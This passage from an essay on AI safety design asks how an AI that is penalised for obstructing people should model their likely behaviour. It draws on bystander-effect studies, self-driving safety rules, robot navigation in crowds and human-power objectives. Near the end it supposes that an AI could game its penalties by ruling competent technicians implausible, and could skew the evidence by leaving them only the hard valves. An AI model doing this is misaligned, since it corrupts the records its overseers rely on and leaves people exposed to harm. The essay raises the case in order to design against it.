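If the AI may take only actions with a small charge, including every possible behaviour leaves it only the null action, although the last row may make this look like the safest choice. People differ in how they respond to the AI as well as in $q$. Suppose the AI wants to phone the technician. It is possible, though absurd, that this technician would have closed the valve if left alone, but will be so startled by the phone that they knock open a second valve and repair neither. For that person, the call does harm of 200. One can invent a similar person for closing the valve or moving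 a box. Only the null action always has a charge of 0, because it is compared with itself.

Adding a behaviour to the set can raise the largest difference but never lower it. The designer therefore needs a reason to leave some behaviours out.

### How often people help

Psychologists have measured something close to $q$ since the 1960s. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put each student alone in a small room to talk over an intercom with other students, whose voices were recordings. One of the recorded students then seemed to have a seizure. Some participants thought nobody else was listening, while others thought one or four other people were. They could not find out what those listeners were doing.

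| Other listeners | Participants | Sought help before the fit ended | Average time to respond | Chance that anyone in such a group helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies a formula that Darley and Latané give in a footnote. If each of $n$ people helps with probability $P$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them helps is

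$$1-(1-P)^n.$$

Each person was much less likely to help in a larger group, but the victim was about as likely to get help by the end of the fit. The prevention probability $q$ is the probability that *anyone* averts the harm. A designer who set $q$ to 31%, the rate for each person, would have the AI close the valve, while one who set it to 84%, the chance that at least one person helps, would have the AI wait.

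How quickly bystanders respond also matters. After 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having received help, while a victim with five listeners had no chance. Five bystanders may therefore be as likely as one to stop a slow leak in time, but much less likely to stop a fast one.

Asking people what they would do would be a risky way to build the set of plausible behaviours. Participants in the larger groups said that the other listeners had made no difference to their behaviour. Many of those who never left the room had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided rather than indifferent.

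*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results covering more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of other people reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the other bystanders were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing. The Psychologist describes an earlier experiment led by Peter Fischer in which participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with others present. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. A rate measured in a mild emergency may therefore be far too low for a serious one.

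Laboratory studies of bystanders use small groups and no real danger. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, watched security-camera recordings of 219 real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders, of whom nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%.

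The 90.9% figure counts interventions, so it is not quite a probability of prevention. Philpot and colleagues included calming gestures and pulling an aggressor away, but also consoling a victim, which may come after the harm. They did not measure whether the help worked. The recordings also came from busy inner-city streets, and according to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*, alcohol may have affected how some bystanders judged the risk.

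Earlier studies of real violence gave much lower figures. Philpot and colleagues report that one study of police files found intervention in 10.8% of assaults and a later one in 73.8%, while observers in bars saw it in 26% to 40%. A set bounded by the lowest and highest published rates would run from about 0.11 to 0.91. Much of that width probably comes from how researchers collected their data, since cameras record things that police files leave out and observers in a crowded bar miss. A designer should check that a study measured the relevant behaviour before using its rate as a limit.

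### Reasonable mistakes on the road

Designers of self-driving cars have to decide which mistakes by other drivers to allow for, because they can't allow for all of them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car with traffic on every side, which can do nothing to guarantee that the other cars won't hit it. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), has the more modest aim that the car should never cause a crash and should be able to compensate for "reasonable" mistakes by other drivers. The model is also meant to avoid very defensive driving, which would confuse people and block traffic.

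*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists the five rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must take care where it can't see far. If it can avoid a crash without causing another, it must do so.

To apply the first two rules, engineers assume limits on other drivers' behaviour, such as how hard they might brake, and use those limits to calculate minimum distances. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), two vehicles are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. By this definition, a car beside another in the next lane is not in danger if there is enough sideways space between them.

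RSS does not set the limits themselves. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, specifies which assumptions about other road users a safety model has to include. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who could jump into the road at any moment. Almost any pedestrian could do this, but drivers who allowed for it could never drive past a pavement with people on it. The standard therefore requires designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. IEEE (2022) lists the 2022 edition as active, with an amendment from 2025. A separate guide, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose and check values for the assumptions.

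In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) define reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". They set the limits for such behaviour using nearly three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, taking the most extreme case recorded for each type of behaviour. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the lead vehicle never braked harder than about 2 metres per second squared.

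At the local speed limit of 50 km/h, a car that brakes this gently needs 48 metres to stop. In an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 12. An AI that relied on the campus braking limit would expect a car making an emergency stop in front of it to travel 36 metres further than it does. (The distances are arithmetic and not from the study.) Even on the same campus, the next case may exceed the most extreme one on record. If the cases are all alike in kind, the next has a 1 in $n+1$ chance of exceeding the largest of the first $n$. That is 1 in 329 for vehicles and 1 in 4 for pedestrians walking ahead of a car, for whom there were only three cases. Certad and colleagues warn that the pedestrian figure may not be representative.

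Blame is another possible criterion. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a method that calculates where other vehicles could go, but leaves out behaviour that would make the other driver solely responsible for a crash. This works tolerably for a car that mainly has to avoid causing harm, but it would be a mistake for the leaking valve. If the technician sleeps through an alarm, the flood may be entirely the technician's fault, so this criterion would exclude sleeping technicians and bring back the competent assumption. The fifth rule of RSS is better here because it requires the car to avoid a crash even when somebody else is to blame.

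### Robots that stop in crowds

A robot crossing a busy room can fail because it counts too many unhelpful behaviours as plausible. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. People get through crowds because others make room for them. A planner that predicts each pedestrian's movements as if the robot weren't there in effect assumes that bystanders won't respond to it.

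Assuming that bystanders won't cooperate can be unsafe. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues completed 488 runs of a robot travelling six metres across a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best planner, which expected people to help avoid collisions. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A simpler planner, which only reacted to whoever was near, failed above 0.55 people per square metre. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how the crowd behaved.

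Freezing is still a problem. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a planner which assumes the worst within fixed limits needs no accurate forecast as long as people stay within them, but that such planning is known to make robots freeze in dense crowds. In simulations for *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a cautious planner had no collisions in 300 trials, but the share of trials in which it ran out of time rose from 7% in sparse crowds to 59% in dense ones. The caution did have a benefit, since the earlier planner it replaced succeeded in only 18% of the dense trials and most of its failures there were collisions.

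A designer can't stop a robot from freezing by adding cooperative pedestrians to the set, because the worst case will still be a pedestrian who doesn't move. The designer has to remove the uncooperative ones, which is dangerous if some people really do behave that way. *HiCrowd* (2026) includes tests in which simulated pedestrians repeat recorded walks and never react to the robot. Some learned planners had more collisions in these tests. HiCrowd's own robot follows people who are already going its way, and it froze least often whether or not the pedestrians reacted. It depends less on strangers stepping aside, so the designer has less need to decide how they will behave.

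### People with habits and false beliefs

Another way to choose behaviours is to model how people make decisions. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, do this for an AI whose objective is to increase human power, which is roughly the number of different goals people can achieve. To judge which goals a person could reach, the AI has to predict what that person would do in pursuit of each one. It does not try to find out which goals the person wants.

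In the model, a person acts from habit with probability $\nu$ and otherwise chooses deliberately but imperfectly:

$$\pi = \nu\,\pi^0 + (1-\nu)\,\text{softmax}_\beta(Q).$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability of each action, and $\pi^0$ is the person's habitual behaviour, which reflects social norms. $Q$ is the person's estimate of how likely each action is to achieve the goal, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose the best action. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never choose wrongly.

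The person's estimates depend on fixed beliefs about what other people will do, and those beliefs can be false. The model can therefore represent a listener who stays put during someone else's seizure because they think another person has gone for help.

People in this model also assume that the AI will take the worst action for them that its commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham say that this is "not for realism". Its purpose is to give the AI a reason to make promises. In the factory, let half of the technician's behaviour be habit, and let that habit close 80% of leaks. The rest is deliberate, with $\beta$ at 3. If the AI has promised nothing, the technician assumes it will block the door, sees no point in going and so goes half the time. Overall, $q$ is $0.4+0.25=0.65$. If the AI has promised to keep the door clear, the technician expects to succeed and chooses to go 95% of the time,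 so $q$ rises to about 0.88. That is enough for the AI to leave the leak to the technician. (The numbers are invented, but the formula is theirs.)

Not all of these choices are cautious. Habits, imperfect choices and false beliefs are meant to be realistic, and they can be wrong in either direction. If $\beta$ is too low, the AI underestimates people and sees less harm in obstructing them, while if it is too high, the AI relies on them to repair too much. Even the pessimistic belief about the AI can lower the estimated harm of blocking the door, because it makes the technician less likely to come at all.

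The follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), drops the worst-action assumption. It assumes that people adapt to the AI's past actions but not to its hidden plans. The caution comes from how the AI values people's power. The AI prefers people to have reliable options, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. It also treats a transfer of power from a stronger person to a weaker one as an improvement.

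These preferences guard against bad luck and inequality, but not against a wrong model of people. Heitzig and Potham recommend squaring each chance of success before adding them up. If the model gives a person a 90% chance of reaching a goal, the AI enters 0.81, even if the true chance is 60% and the correct entry is 0.36. To hedge against such errors, a designer would have to let $\nu$, $\beta$ and the beliefs vary, and would again have to decide how far each could vary.

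### Bystanders who fail together

As with the technicians who shared an alarm, the chance that anyone helps depends on more than how reliable each person is. Suppose five people each help 31% of the time, as in Darley and Latané's largest groups. If they all help on the same occasions, the chance that at least one helps is 31%. If those occasions overlap as little as possible, someone always helps. The 84% in the earlier table assumes independence, which the experiment could not test because each participant was really alone.

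In the camera study, about 23% of bystanders intervened. If they had all decided independently in groups of 16, roughly 1.5% of victims would have received no help, but 9.1% received none. Part of the gap is due to conflicts with few witnesses. Some of it may be due to bystanders taking cues from one another or all misreading the same situation.

A set of plausible behaviours should include patterns for the whole group, such as a night when everybody trusts the same faulty alarm, because separate limits for each person will miss them. Certad and colleagues, for instance, counted each pedestrian in a group as a separate case, although friends walking together may well step off the kerb together.

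Copies of one AI model are an extreme case. If five monitoring agents run on the same model and one overlooks a leak, the other four are likely to overlook it too, so the group may be hardly more reliable than one agent. An update can also change all five at once and make their old records useless. Evidence about one model may not apply to another, as the sepsis experiment showed.

A designer also cannot assume that AI agents behave like the people they imitate. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, ran the seizure experiment on simulated people based on a Llama 3 model. Standard agents took responsibility nearly 100% of the time in groups of every size. When the researchers added a module for imagining how a situation might unfold, the rates became 100%, 62% and 38%, close to those of Darley and Latané's students. But the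 researchers already knew the human result and judged the module by how well it matched. For an emergency that nobody has studied, a designer would not know which version of the agents to trust, and one who used the standard version would unknowingly adopt the competent assumption.

One advantage of AI bystanders is that their designers can agree on rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted RSS to guarantee that there would be no crashes if everyone followed it. According to *TASC* (2026), ORCA, a common method for robots, assumes that each robot does half the work of avoiding a collision. Such an agreement is a good reason to remove behaviours from the plausible set, provided that the other agents have adopted it. If only one robot uses ORCA, the other may not do its half.

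### Who chooses the set, and when

An AI that chose its own behaviour set could lower its penalties without changing what it does. It could cut the penalty for blocking the door from 95 to 60 by declaring every technician with a $q$ above 0.6 implausible. It could also distort the evidence by closing the easy valves itself and leaving the technician only those that stick. The technician's record would then get worse, and obstructing them would seem less harmful.

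Companies have similar incentives. A carmaker that assumes other drivers brake gently can let its cars follow more closely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want manufacturers to settle the values in RSS with regulators early. Fixing the set of plausible behaviours before the AI calculates any charge has the same purpose as the fixed safe default in Chen's insurance contracts.

But a fixed set can become outdated. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites evidence that limits fixed at design time become unsafe or too conservative as roads and weather change. Limits that match average drivers may be too lax in bad conditions and too strict in good ones. It would be better to fix the procedure for updating the limits in advance, including which records count and who may make updates, and to prevent the AI from changing that procedure.

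A confidence interval is an obvious procedure. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest it for their sets of plausible behaviour. Here it is for a technician who closed 80% of leaking valves before the factory installed the AI:

| Record | 95% interval for $q$ | AI minimising its worst loss | Charge for blocking the technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% | Closes | 97 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | Waits | 87 |
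| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% | Waits | 82 |

The set of plausible technicians narrows as evidence accumulates, without anyone having to argue about who belongs in it, but the designer still has to choose a confidence level. If technicians closed 80 of 100 valves, a 99% interval starts at about 68%, so the AI closes the valve instead of waiting. Because the confidence level can change the decision, the designer should choose it before seeing which decision it produces.

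An interval also accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It applies to future behaviour only if the technician keeps behaving as they did on record, and the arrival of an AI is a good reason to doubt that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar point about testing cars in simulators. A simulator that predicts crashes accurately for one way of driving may fail for another, because the new one may include an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. They calculate that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the driving would have to be repeated after every software change.

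The factory's managers can do better, at least for small leaks. They can pick some at random, have the AI leave them alone, and record what the technician does now that an AI is on duty. The managers should pick the leaks themselves, because an AI that picked them could still influence the record. This won't work for a leak that could destroy the factory. For those leaks, the managers would have to rely on drills, and a technician who knows it is a drill may be unusually attentive.
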